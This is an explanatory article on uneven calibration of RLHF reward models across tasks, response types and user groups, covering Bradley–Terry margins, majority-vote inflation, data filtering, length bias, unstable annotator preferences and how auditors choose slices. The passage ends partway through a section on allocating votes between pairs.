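# Uneven calibration of reward models across tasks, response types and groups of users

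## What a reward model's confidence means

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to human comparisons of responses, then use its scores to train a language model, because people cannot grade every response that training produces. The gap between two responses' scores implies a probability that a person will prefer one to the other, and this probability is the reward model's confidence. A reward model is well calibrated if these probabilities match how often people actually prefer each response. Calibration can be uneven, since the probabilities may be accurate for common, clear requests but far off for ambiguous or controversial ones, for some kinds of task, or for some groups of users.

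### From comparisons to scores

The raw material is the preference pair: one prompt with two responses, of which an annotator says which is better. In the usual construction, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, engineers take an existing language model, attach a small layer that outputs a single number, and adjust the whole until chosen responses tend to score higher than rejected ones. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If response A has score r_A and response B has score r_B, then

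P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The difference r_A − r_B is the margin, and the predicted probability that A is preferred is 1/(1 + e^(−margin)). If A scores 2.4 and B scores 1.0, the margin is 1.4 and the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−1.4)), or about 0.80. The model therefore predicts that about eight people in ten would choose A.

The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the annotator's choice. In the case above, it is 0.22 if the annotator chose A and 1.62 if the annotator chose B. If 80% of a large group of annotators choose A, the average penalty is lowest when the predicted probability is exactly 0.80, so the margin can reasonably be read as a forecast of human choices.

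In a Bradley–Terry reward model, only differences between scores for the same prompt carry meaning. Adding ten points to every response to one prompt changes none of the margins between them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves more generally that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt changes neither the preference probabilities nor the best policy (the policy is the language model in training). So a score of 7 for a poem and 3 for a piece of tax advice does not mean that the poem is better, or that the model is surer about it. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested comparisons across prompts on 948 responses from real chat logs, each marked by whether the user had reacted well or badly. It measured how often a reward model scored a well-received response above a badly received one from anywhere in the set. Conventional models trained on preference pairs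 did clearly worse than the paper's own model, which had learned from graded user feedback. Anyone auditing a Bradley–Terry model slice by slice should therefore compare margins rather than raw scores.

The textbook describes two main uses for a trained reward model. In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates several responses to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the score is the reward, and training shifts the policy towards higher-scoring responses. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on their size. If the reward model exaggerates the difference in score between two responses that people disagree about, training can push the policy towards one of them more strongly than people's views warrant.

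### Calibration and accuracy

A reward model is calibrated if people choose the response it favours in 70% of the pairs where it gives that response a 70% chance of being preferred, and likewise at every other level of confidence. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) plots how often people preferred the higher-scoring response at each size of margin, against the curve that the formula predicts. A model trained and tested on helpfulness comparisons followed the curve very closely. One trained and tested on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons was slightly under-confident, meaning that people agreed with it a little more often than its margins implied. Each curve pools everything in its own test set, so the plot doesn't show how well calibrated either model was on any particular kind of prompt.

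Accuracy, by contrast, is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the human-preferred response higher, regardless of the margin. Doubling every score in the example above raises the margin from 1.4 to 2.8 and the predicted probability from 0.80 to 0.94, but doesn't change the ranking or the accuracy. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of reward models on a public benchmark and found a strong but imperfect correlation with the models' accuracy. An accuracy leaderboard is therefore a fair first guess at which models are well calibrated overall, but a poor substitute for measuring calibration.

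Where people disagree, accuracy also has an upper limit. Suppose 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B. A model that always scores A higher agrees with a randomly drawn person 60% of the time, and one that sometimes favours B does worse. The highest possible accuracy is therefore 60%, though it looks like a weakness in a table of accuracies by slice. Predicting a probability of 0.95 for A is an error, however, because it implies that 95 people in 100 would choose A. The training penalty averages 1.23 at that prediction, compared with 0.67 at the correct 0.60. The overconfident prediction is even worse than predicting 0.50 for every pair, which gives a penalty of 0.69.

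Annotator agreement in real datasets is well below 100%. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average share of annotators who sided with the majority on a pair was 63% in MultiPref and 74% in HelpSteer2, both general chat comparisons, and 84% in a set of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Each pair had only a handful of votes (four in MultiPref), so these averages are rough estimates of the ceiling.

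The ceiling on accuracy applies when a model is scored against one person's vote. Many datasets keep only the majority's choice for each pair, and the ceiling disappears when a model is scored against that label. A model that favours A on the 60/40 pair then scores 100%. The label also affects measured calibration. If every 60/40 pair in a test set is recorded as a win for the majority's choice, a prediction of 0.95 looks almost exactly right, and a prediction of 0.60, which matches the real split, looks underconfident. It helps to know which kind of label an audit used before interpreting its figures. Halpern and colleagues don't report accuracy because they want their models to match the split itself, not pick the majority's winner.

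### Share of people, or chance of being correct

Papers on reward models use the word "calibration" for agreement with two different targets, often without remark. One is the share of people who prefer a response. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, define it as the probability that an annotator drawn at random from a stated population prefers one response to the other. On their account a good judge should be able to tell a 50/50 question from an 80/20 one, and both from a question with an objectively certain answer. (Their own experiments drew the votes from a language model playing randomly assigned personas, so the definition is on firmer ground than the population behind their numbers.)

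The other target is the probability that a response is correct. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an expected calibration error, roughly the average gap between predicted and observed rates, of 5.18% for its best model and 26.72% for the baseline, measured against benchmark labels that GPT-4o and human checkers had verified. Peng and colleagues report 2.76% for their model and 8.81% for an older one called ArmoRM. Their confidence is the probability of picking the response that the benchmark marks as correct, after they fitted a rescaling of the margins on half of the test data. The low errors in these papers don't show whether a prediction of 0.70 means that seven in ten people would agree.

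The two targets, human preference and correctness, coincide when nearly everyone can see which answer is right. They differ when, for example, a fluent explanation contains a slip that most readers miss. If 70% of people prefer it to a clumsier but correct explanation, a model calibrated to people should give it 0.70, while a model calibrated to correctness should give it something near zero. With two competent poems, a model can still be calibrated to the share of people who prefer the first, but there is no correct answer to calibrate to.

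A reward model's design does not show whether its probability refers to human preference or to correctness. The textbook distinguishes preference reward models from outcome reward models, which learn from answers marked right or wrong and predict the probability of correctness directly. But developers also train ordinary Bradley–Terry models on pairs of one right and one wrong answer. These use the same formula as preference models, so only the labels determine what the probability refers to. Benchmarks also divide between preference and correctness. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses correctness, partly because human preference labels introduce subjectivity. It includes 102 prompts with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. On these, a model earns credit for scoring every right answer above every wrong one, and for keeping the gap between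 right and wrong larger than the spread among the right answers. A model that scores "red" far above "green" loses marks, which is a kind of check on confidence that doesn't rely on polling people.

"Confidence" can also mean how sure a chatbot says it is of its own claims, such as 90% sure of a date, and a sizeable literature checks how often such claims turn out true. Thies and colleagues rightly separate that question from their own, because the chatbot's 90% is about the truth of its own statement, while a reward model's 90% is about a comparison between two responses. A good result on one is no evidence about the other. The two are easy to confuse with judges like those Li and colleagues study, which are language models that write out their probability in words, but that probability is still a forecast of human preference.

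### How a perfect average hides two errors

In a hypothetical audit of 1,000 preference pairs, a reward model gives the higher-scoring response in every pair a 0.80 probability of being preferred. In 800 of the pairs, the better response is fairly clear, and people choose the higher-scoring one 87.5% of the time. The other 200 pairs are contested, meaning that informed annotators disagree about which response is better, and people split evenly between the two.

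| Slice | Pairs | Predicted rate | Observed rate | Times people chose the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 800 | 0.80 | 0.875 | 700 |
| Contested | 200 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 100 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 800 |

Overall, people chose the favoured response 800 times in 1,000, exactly as predicted, so the calibration error for the pool is zero. But the model's confidence is wrong on both the clear and the contested pairs. It predicted 640 agreements on the clear pairs and there were 700, which makes it under-confident by 7.5 percentage points. On the contested pairs it predicted 160 and there were 100, which makes it overconfident by 30 points. The pooled figure hides both errors because the 60 extra agreements on the clear pairs offset the 60 missing from the contested ones.

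Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either. The model scores 87.5% on the clear slice and 50% on the contested slice, which is the most an even split allows. The error is entirely in the margins. The model's margin is 1.39 on every pair, whereas a calibrated model would have a margin of about 1.95 on the clear pairs and zero on the contested ones.

Calibration groups cases only by their predicted probability, so any two kinds of case that receive the same prediction can offset each other. Thies and colleagues illustrate this with two weather forecasts that both give rain a 30% chance. It rains on 20% of the days with the first and 40% of the days with the second, and the pooled rate is exactly 30%. A contested share of one pair in five is realistic. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found diverging preferences in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2,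 although its criteria also count pairs well short of an even split.

### Ambiguous, controversial and difficult prompts

A vote can split evenly for several reasons, and what a reward model should do depends on the reason. Zhang and colleagues read samples of pairs with divided votes from both datasets and sorted them by cause.

An ambiguous prompt has several reasonable readings, so different responses can each be right. For example, one user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", referring to a type of database. One response introduced itself as a robust, scalable server, while the other imitated the server's command line and waited for input. Annotators who preferred different responses were in effect judging them by different readings of the prompt. Another sentence from the user would probably have made the intended reading clear. Without it, a reward model's accurate prediction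 is a probability near the actual split among annotators.

With a controversial prompt, everyone understands the request but people disagree about what a good answer would be. Another user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response rejected the idea and the other listed some ways. More detail in the prompt would do little to resolve the annotators' disagreement, which is about what an assistant ought to do.

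A prompt is difficult rather than contested, in the strict sense, when informed people would agree on the right answer but others may not recognise it. One number theory prompt in the sample asked for an algorithm to find a generator of a multiplicative group, and a response offered the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which is a method for finding primes. A mathematician would see the error at once, but a lay annotator might not. Annotators may split on such a pair too, but the split reflects what they know and should shrink with more time or better-qualified judges. The choice of target matters most for these pairs, because a confidence of 0.55 could accurately forecast how lay annotators would vote and still be a bad estimate of which response is correct.

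A two-to-two split among four annotators looks the same in all these cases, so an auditor cannot tell from the vote count which case applies. Reading the pairs helps somewhat, but when three of the authors independently labelled new examples with causes, they agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 on one dataset and 0.58 on the other, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The most common cause they found in both datasets was a difference in length, which can occur even when the prompt has no problems. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the two responses were 356 and 53 words long. The question is clear, harmless and easy, but annotators still disagreed about the answers. An auditor who grouped pairs by prompt alone would have put this one among the clear cases.

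## Why reward models handle clear cases better than contested ones

The reward model in the hypothetical audit above gave clear and contested pairs the same margin. Real reward models tend towards the same failure for at least six reasons. Some come from how developers collect and clean the votes, and others from how they fit scores to those votes. Each needs a different fix and shows up differently in audit data, so it helps to identify which ones apply before changing anything.

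### Majority votes sharpen the labels

Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B. The matching margin is the natural logarithm of 60/40, or 0.41. Now suppose the developers ask three people about each pair and record only the majority's choice. All three choose A with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two do with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. Over many pairs like this one, A is the recorded winner 64.8% of the time, and the best-fitting margin rises to 0.61. With five raters, A wins the majority 68.3% of the time and the margin becomes 0.77.

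| People who prefer A | A wins a vote of three | A wins a vote of five |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 75% | 84.4% | 89.6% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% |

An exactly even split stays even as long as the model treats many such pairs alike. The distortion in the table is largest at 75%, where there is a solid majority but the minority is still sizeable.

In *How many labelers do you have?*, Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) prove for a simple statistical model that, as the data grow, a classifier fitted to majority votes learns to rank cases correctly, but its margins settle at a value that depends on the number of raters. That value grows roughly with the square root of the number of raters, so quadrupling the raters about doubles the margins. In effect, the classifier is calibrated to the chance that a majority will choose a given answer, not the chance that one person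 will.

Memorisation makes this worse. Each pair has a single recorded winner, and a large model can memorise thousands of them. The training penalty for a correctly remembered winner is 0.31 at a margin of 1, 0.007 at a margin of 5 and 0.00005 at a margin of 10. Because the penalty keeps falling as the margin grows, no finite margin is best. The margins stop growing only because the developers stop training or penalise large scores, so their final size depends more on those choices than on what people think. Closely split pairs can also end up with large margins, because a two-to-one vote recorded as a single winner produces the same pressure as a unanimous one. Collecting only one vote per pair has the same effect. The penalty reaches a minimum at a finite margin only if the data keep votes on both sides of the pair.

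Zhang and colleagues trained some Bradley–Terry models on majority winners and others on every annotator's vote. On MultiPref pairs where nobody rejected the majority's choice, the average probability given to the response the model scored higher was 0.79 with majority labels and 0.67 with all votes. On pairs that most annotators had called a tie, it was 0.66 with majority labels and 0.58 with all votes. The differences on HelpSteer2 were in the same direction but smaller. Majority labels therefore make predictions more confident, but they can't be the whole explanation, because even the models trained on every vote gave similar margins to pairs that annotators disagreed on and pairs they agreed on.

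An auditor can check whether majority labels made a reward model overconfident by comparing its probabilities with both the majority winners and the individual votes. If the probabilities match how often responses win the majority but exceed their share of individual votes, this suggests that majority labels caused the overconfidence.

A reward model trained on majority-vote labels can overstate how many people agree with them, even though majority voting itself tends to be underconfident. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) finds this underconfidence across 39 human datasets, but it concerns the chance that the winning label is correct. A two-to-one vote, for example, implies a 67% chance, and such estimates tend to be too low.

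### One score cannot separate indifference from conflict

Even if every vote is kept, pooling can make strong disagreement look like indifference. Suppose 60% of people favour A by a margin of 2 and the other 40% favour B by a margin of 2. Someone in the larger camp picks A with probability 0.881, and someone in the smaller camp with probability 0.119. The pooled probability is 0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.119 = 0.576, which corresponds to a margin of 0.31, close to a tie. A population in which everyone found the two responses almost interchangeable would produce the same result.

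The forecast of 0.576 is correct for a randomly drawn person, but it is about 30 percentage points too low for the larger camp and 46 too high for the smaller one. The Bradley–Terry formula cannot represent this difference. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) states the formula's assumption that random variation among annotators follows one fixed distribution for every prompt and every pair. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that disagreement can therefore show up only as a smaller margin.

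The fixed distribution can also make pooled forecasts overconfident, because the model adds margins across comparisons, but the share of people who favor a response doesn't add up this way. Suppose the larger camp places a third response, C, 2 below B, and the smaller camp places it 2 above B. The pooled margin between B and C is again 0.31. A model that has learned from these two comparisons must put A ahead of C by 0.61, which gives A a predicted 0.65 chance of beating C, compared with a real figure of 0.60. With five responses spaced this way, the model gives the first a 0.77 chance of beating the last. The real figure is still 0.60, because only 60% of people lean toward the first response.

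*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) relates reward learning from conflicting annotators to the Borda count, a voting rule in which a response's score is the chance that a random person prefers it to a random alternative. A response that half of people rank first and half rank last scores 0.5, and so does one that everybody ranks in the middle, so the score does not distinguish between them.

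A reward model fitted to every vote can give a large margin to a pair of responses when the vote is unanimous and a margin near zero when it is evenly split. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that an aggregated reward cannot distinguish full agreement from an even split, which is too strong a claim for such a model. However, a single score cannot show whether an even split comes from strong feelings on both sides or from general indifference.

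More pairwise comparisons won't reveal the mix of annotator types either. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone cannot identify this mix, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. Having the model output a variance with each score is also not enough. Fang and colleagues show that doubling every score and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so the choices cannot determine the overall scale of the scores or the standard deviations.

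An auditor can look for strong disagreement by asking annotators how strongly they prefer one response over another. MultiPref records whether annotators found their preferred response slightly or significantly better. In 11% of its pairs, Zhang and colleagues found that some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other. If a reward model gives the two responses in such a pair similar scores, the small margin may accurately predict that annotators will split, but it doesn't show that they are indifferent.

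### Filtering removes contested pairs

Many contested pairs never reach the reward model, because developers treat disagreement as a sign of bad data. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes this process for a public NVIDIA dataset of about 10,000 pairs. Three annotators scored each response for helpfulness from 0 to 4. If their scores differed by more than 2 points, two more annotators scored the response. The team then kept the three sets of annotations that agreed most, and annotators who consistently disagreed with others were removed during quality control. The team also dropped any pair in which the remaining helpfulness scores for either response still differed by more than 2 points.

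The last step removed about 10% of the samples, and filtering overall removed about half of all annotations. Agreement on helpfulness rose from a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.47 in the initial collection to 0.79 in the release, though clearer instructions to annotators also contributed.

Keeping only the closest three scores can thin out the contested cases and also make some of them look uncontested. Suppose the first three annotators give a response 4, 4 and 1, and the two extra annotators give it 3 and 0. The closest three scores are 4, 4 and 3, so the average rises from 2.4 to 3.7 and the spread falls to one point. The response then passes the final check as one that all the annotators liked, although they disagreed about it.

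Wang and colleagues filtered out the HelpSteer2 data on which annotators disagreed most because they had found that noisy scores could confuse the model. They set the cut-off for disagreement at 2 points because they recognised that some differences reflect taste. But they took the validation set from the same filtered data, so a reward model can look well calibrated on it without being tested on the most contested pairs. Zhang and colleagues could study disagreement in HelpSteer2 only by going back to the unfiltered annotations.

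The best evidence of filtering is usually in the dataset's documentation, where an auditor can compare the number of votes collected with the number released. If calibration is good on the official test split but much worse on the discarded votes, or on new votes for similar prompts, filtering is a likely cause of the gap.

### Rare tasks and groups contribute little to the loss

Training minimises the average penalty over all pairs, so a task that supplies 2% of the pairs has little influence on the result. Suppose the model predicts 0.95 on that task when real support is 60%. The average penalty there is 1.23 instead of the achievable 0.67, as calculated earlier, but this adds only 0.011 to the overall average. Lowering the average penalty on the other 98% of pairs by 0.012 would more than offset this, so a developer who picks the training run with the lowest overall loss would pick the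 run that is miscalibrated on this task.

Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) argue in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment* that merging datasets weights each by its share of the pairs, so the reward model is likely to drift towards the preferences in the largest. They also trained separate reward models on five common datasets and tested each model on all five. Training on one dataset could lower accuracy on the others to below that of the starting model, so what a model learns from a large dataset won't necessarily help it on a small one.

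Some tasks are missing from the training data entirely. HelpSteer2 excludes non-English prompts and prompts that contain code, because its annotators were US-based English speakers without programming expertise. If a reward model is trained only on this dataset, its confidence about code is extrapolated from other kinds of prompts.

Low weight in the training data does less harm when the prompt identifies the task, because a flexible model can then learn a separate pattern for that task, given enough examples. Groups of users are harder, because a standard reward model receives the prompt and the response but no information about who is judging. If 80% of a large group and 20% of a small one prefer response A, and the small group supplies a tenth of the votes, the pooled rate is 74%. Recruiting until both groups supply equal numbers of votes moves the pooled rate to 50%, which may be fairer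 but still matches neither group's rate.

Sparse coverage can make a reward model overconfident on one rare task and underconfident on another. If sparse coverage is the cause, calibration error should vary with each task's share of the training pairs. A more decisive test is to retrain with a few hundred extra pairs from the suspect task and see whether its calibration error shrinks.

### Length and style stand in for substance

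In the training set that *RRM* (2024) examined, the preferred response was the longer one in around 60% of pairs. A reward model can therefore do better than chance by favoring longer responses regardless of content, and it continues to favor them in pairs where the content provides little basis for choosing.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested how much reward models' accuracy depends on response length. They trained models on three datasets, then trained them again after balancing the data so that longer responses were preferred no more often than shorter ones. Accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance, on WebGPT, a set of human comparisons between long answers to questions. On technical questions from StackExchange, it fell from 70% to 61.9%. They also found that the pairs the model learned easily during training were those in which the longer response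 was preferred, and that its confident mistakes were also related to length.

A simple decomposition shows why this does most damage on contested pairs. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat a reward as the sum of a quality score and a bias that depends only on a feature such as length. Suppose the bias favours the longer response by 0.8:

| Margin from quality alone | Correct probability for the longer response | Predicted probability | Error |
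|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (longer response is better) | 0.88 | 0.94 | 6 points |
| 0 (people split evenly) | 0.50 | 0.69 | 19 points |

The bias is the same in both rows. It matters more in the second because the curve that turns margins into probabilities is steepest at zero. (If the shorter response is better by 2, the error is 11 points.)

Huang and colleagues estimated how much response length contributed to the scores of 33 reward models and subtracted that contribution. Accuracy on a standard benchmark rose by 3.1 points on average, although it fell by a point for at least one model. This suggests that length had made most of these models less accurate. The method assumes that length is unrelated to quality on average, but the two are often related, since a longer answer may contain more of what the user needs.

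Other features of style have similar effects. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) took questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and generated pairs of responses that differed in one respect, such as jargon or vagueness. Reward models preferred the altered versions at rates that differed from people's by more than 50% for vagueness and jargon, but by about 15% for structured formatting. The paper calls this gap miscalibration, but it compares how often models and people choose a version and doesn't test the models' probabilities.

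To check for a shortcut, an auditor can sort the contested pairs by difference in length. If predicted probabilities rise with that difference but people's votes don't change, the model is using length even though it doesn't affect people's choices. The same check works for headings, bullet points or hedging phrases.

### Some recorded preferences are unstable

All the explanations so far assume that annotators' votes express opinions they already hold. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) dispute this in the position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They draw on decades of survey research in which people asked the same political question months apart often gave unrelated answers. Some had no opinion and answered to be cooperative, while others formed one on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind.

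The researchers also found that individual annotators were inconsistent in two datasets where people scored prompts or responses on scales of about 100 points. In PRISM, a collection of conversations with chatbots, the same annotator's scores for near-identical items differed by at least 15 points in 20% of comparisons. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the figure for similar prompts was 36%. One PRISM annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. A PluriHarms annotator scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

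The authors then classified 44 of the PRISM cases in which the text was identical each time. They judged that 57% reflected no real opinion and 32% an opinion constructed on the spot, often because the annotator could reasonably judge the reply in more than one way. These cases were already picked for inconsistency, so the percentages don't show that most votes reflect no real opinion. The authors also accept that choosing between two concrete responses can be easier than answering the survey questions they cite, and that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality probably rest on stable preferences. The problem of unstable preferences should therefore be worst on value-laden prompts.

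Instability in annotators' answers affects calibration differently depending on whether it is random. If a fifth of annotators answer at random, measured support falls from 90% to 82% in a clear case, but only from 60% to 58% in a contested one. Wording and presentation order do more harm because they push many people the same way. A reward model can learn these effects and be perfectly calibrated to the question as the developers worded it, then fail when someone phrases it differently.

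In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Part of this gap could arise because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts, so the verdicts are sensitive to who is included, but this doesn't show that the new verdicts are better. The researchers also note that the effect of such filtering on a reward model's performance is untested.

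Their tests are still useful to an auditor because they compare each annotator's answers with one another. HelpSteer2's quality control removed annotators who disagreed with others, and so may have removed people with firm but unusual views. Repeating a few items, rewording some and swapping the order of responses would instead identify annotators whose own answers are inconsistent. These checks would not detect that one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" while a colleague always takes it to mean "supportive", because both would answer consistently.

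### How much of the gap more data would close

Even a perfectly calibrated reward model would have lower accuracy and a higher loss where people disagree, so part of the difference in performance between clear and contested cases isn't due to a flaw in the model. But disagreement alone doesn't account for poor calibration.

Annotator error is a better reason to discount disagreement. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) leaves out items with only three annotations because a lone dissenter may have clicked the wrong button, whereas two random mistakes on the same item may be 100 times less likely than one. If most dissent comes from such mistakes, majority votes and filters correct the labels. Cheng and colleagues also find that majority votes can give more reliable rankings when the statistical model misdescribes how raters differ, although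 the margins remain inflated. Dissenters also sometimes miss errors in a response. Zhang and colleagues linked 24% of the divided pairs they sampled from HelpSteer2 to response errors, and on those pairs a model that seems overconfident given the split vote may be factually correct.

Slips and missed errors can't explain most of the gap, since Zhang and colleagues attribute most disagreements to underspecified prompts and style. Collecting more data would help with some causes more than others, and sparse coverage of tasks is the only one it would straightforwardly fix.

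| Cause | Effect of more pairs collected in the same way | Data that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | None; the margins settle at the wrong size | Every annotator's vote on each pair |
| Conflict that looks like indifference | None | Rankings of three or more responses, and a model that can represent different camps |
| Filtering | None; the filter removes the new contested pairs too | The discarded votes |
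| Rare tasks | Error shrinks, slowly if the task stays rare | Extra pairs from those tasks |
| Rare groups of users | None, if the mix of groups stays the same | Votes linked to groups, and a model that receives that information |
| Length and style shortcuts | The shortcut persists | Pairs in which the shorter or plainer response wins |
| Unstable preferences | Random slips average out; wording effects remain | Repeated and reworded questions |

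## Choosing the slices and collecting the labels

An auditor needs suitable test data to work out which of these causes affects a particular reward model. The auditor first chooses the slices, then decides whose preferences the model should predict, and only then divides a limited number of human votes among the pairs. The order matters because a way of dividing votes that suits one slice can be useless for another.

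### Properties of the prompt, the responses and the judge

Some slices depend on the prompt's task, topic, language or ambiguity. Others depend on how the two responses compare, such as whether they differ greatly in length, whether one refuses and the other complies, or whether they are near-paraphrases. Slices can also depend on who is judging, such as people of a certain background, experts in the subject or a single rater.

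The kind of slice limits what a later repair can do. A standard reward model scores one response to a prompt at a time. If it is overconfident on medical prompts, developers can detect those prompts and shrink the score differences on them. If it overrates long answers or refusals, they can adjust the score of each one. Near-paraphrases are harder to correct, because whether a response is a paraphrase depends on the other response, which the model doesn't receive. When the slice depends on who is judging, a repair needs information about that person. *PEBS* (Raj) fits a separate correction for each rater from a sample of that rater's own scores, so it helps only with raters who have already supplied some scores.

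Auditors can't always tell which kind of slice an error belongs to. Suppose an audit finds poor calibration on Hindi prompts. The reward model may handle Hindi badly, or it may handle Hindi well but predict the preferences of the American annotators whose votes trained it. The auditor could ask the Hindi speakers who judged those responses to judge a few hundred English pairs as well. If the model also predicts their English votes badly, the problem is probably whose preferences it learned, which more Hindi text won't fix.

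### Sorting pairs into slices

A program can measure length or identify a language, but people have to judge whether a prompt is ambiguous or two responses are paraphrases. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) took 25 pairs from each of six datasets. Three annotators voted on whether each prompt had several correct answers and whether the two responses were paraphrases. Of the 150 pairs, 26 were paraphrases. With one preference vote per pair, sampling error alone would be about ten percentage points for a slice that small, so an auditor interested in a rare slice should search for extra examples.

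To label thousands of pairs, auditors usually need a classifier, often a language model given a written definition of the slice. They should check by hand a random sample of the pairs it put in the slice and another of the pairs it left out. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar check of a GPT-4o judge that decided which of two responses better expressed a given value. On 120 hand-labelled comparisons, the judge's accuracy varied between values in a way that one overall figure would have hidden. It was right 85.8% of the time about secular versus traditional values, but 78.3% of the time about self-expression versus survival (roughly, personal autonomy versus economic and physical security).

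Classifier mistakes dilute a slice with pairs that don't belong in it, and the effect is large when the slice is rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs have ambiguous prompts, and a classifier catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the rest. The slice then contains 90 ambiguous pairs and 90 others. If the reward model is overconfident by 20 points on ambiguous pairs and well calibrated elsewhere, its measured overconfidence on the slice will be only 10 points.

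Slices also overlap. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues let each pair that divided annotators have several causes, and the shares they report for MultiPref add up to 161%. It is better to count a pair in every slice it belongs to than to force it into one and lose this information. When two overlapping slices both look miscalibrated, the auditor can compare them. If mathematics prompts and long responses both show overconfidence, the auditor can check short responses to mathematics prompts and long responses to other prompts. If only the long responses are miscalibrated, mathematics isn't the cause. But intersections soon contain too little data, and ten yes-or-no properties produce 1,024 combinations, so an auditor has to choose in advance the few that matter.

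### Fixing the slices before seeing the results

An auditor who tries enough slices will find one that looks miscalibrated by chance. If a reward model is perfectly calibrated and the auditor runs 40 independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, on average two will raise a false alarm, and the chance of at least one is 87%. Writing down the slices beforehand makes clear how many tests there were. Unexpected patterns are still worth testing, but on pairs set aside for that purpose.

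The reward model's own score should never define a slice. In the hypothetical audit described earlier, every pair had the same margin, so sorting by margin would put them all in one slice, where the error is zero. A similar mistake is to treat pairs with small margins as the ambiguous ones. A model that is overconfident on ambiguous pairs gives many of them large margins, so its worst errors would be in the "clear" slice. Margins also differ between reward models, so slices with the same name would contain different pairs for each model.

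### Whose preferences the model should predict

The voters' preferences become the standard for calibration, so the auditor should specify the group before recruiting anyone. The annotator pool is a reasonable target for checking whether training worked, since the reward model learned from people like those in the pool. For a product, the expected users matter more. A specific group, such as nurses, is the right target if the product is for them or if an average might hide how badly the model predicts their preferences.

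*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) shows how an average can hide a worse result for one group. Small panels of participants chose a language model by average rating, and the researchers then checked how well the choice suited other people. In the US data, panels of 100 white participants tended to choose models that suited the whole population slightly better than those chosen by representative panels, but non-white participants were worse off.

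The instructions given to annotators also affect what a reward model is calibrated to predict. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to assess whether code had enough comments and followed established style. PRISM's participants had no guidelines on what makes a response good. A model calibrated to the HelpSteer3 votes predicts the choices of people who follow NVIDIA's guidelines, and ordinary users may choose differently.

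Whether the judge wrote the prompt also matters. Outside annotators had to guess which reading the user meant by "Pretend you are a postgresql server". In PRISM and the Chatbot Arena votes, people judged answers to their own prompts, so a prompt that looks ambiguous to an outsider may have been clear to the judge.

If the available raters differ from the users, the auditor can reweight their votes. Suppose 80% of the raters are under 40 but only half of the users are. Younger raters choose the model's favoured response 70% of the time and older ones 50%. The raw average is 66%, so a model that predicts 66% looks calibrated. Weighting the two age groups equally, to match the users, gives 60%, so the model is overconfident by six percentage points for users.

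Reweighting reduces precision, because a few older raters account for half the result. With 1,000 votes split this way, the weighted estimate is about as precise as an unweighted one from 640. Reweighting also assumes that older raters resemble older users, which is doubtful if the raters are all crowdworkers, and it can't represent groups from which no raters were recruited. The prompts may need reweighting too, since a test set that is one-third mathematics gives a misleading average for users who rarely ask about it.

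### One vote on many pairs, or many votes on few

Suppose an auditor wants the average calibration error of a slice, meaning how far the predicted probabilities lie above or below people's actual support on average. The slice has N pairs, and K randomly drawn raters judge each one. Two sources of chance affect the estimate: which pairs are in the sample, and which raters judged them. Its variance is

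variance = (V_pairs + V_votes / K) / N.

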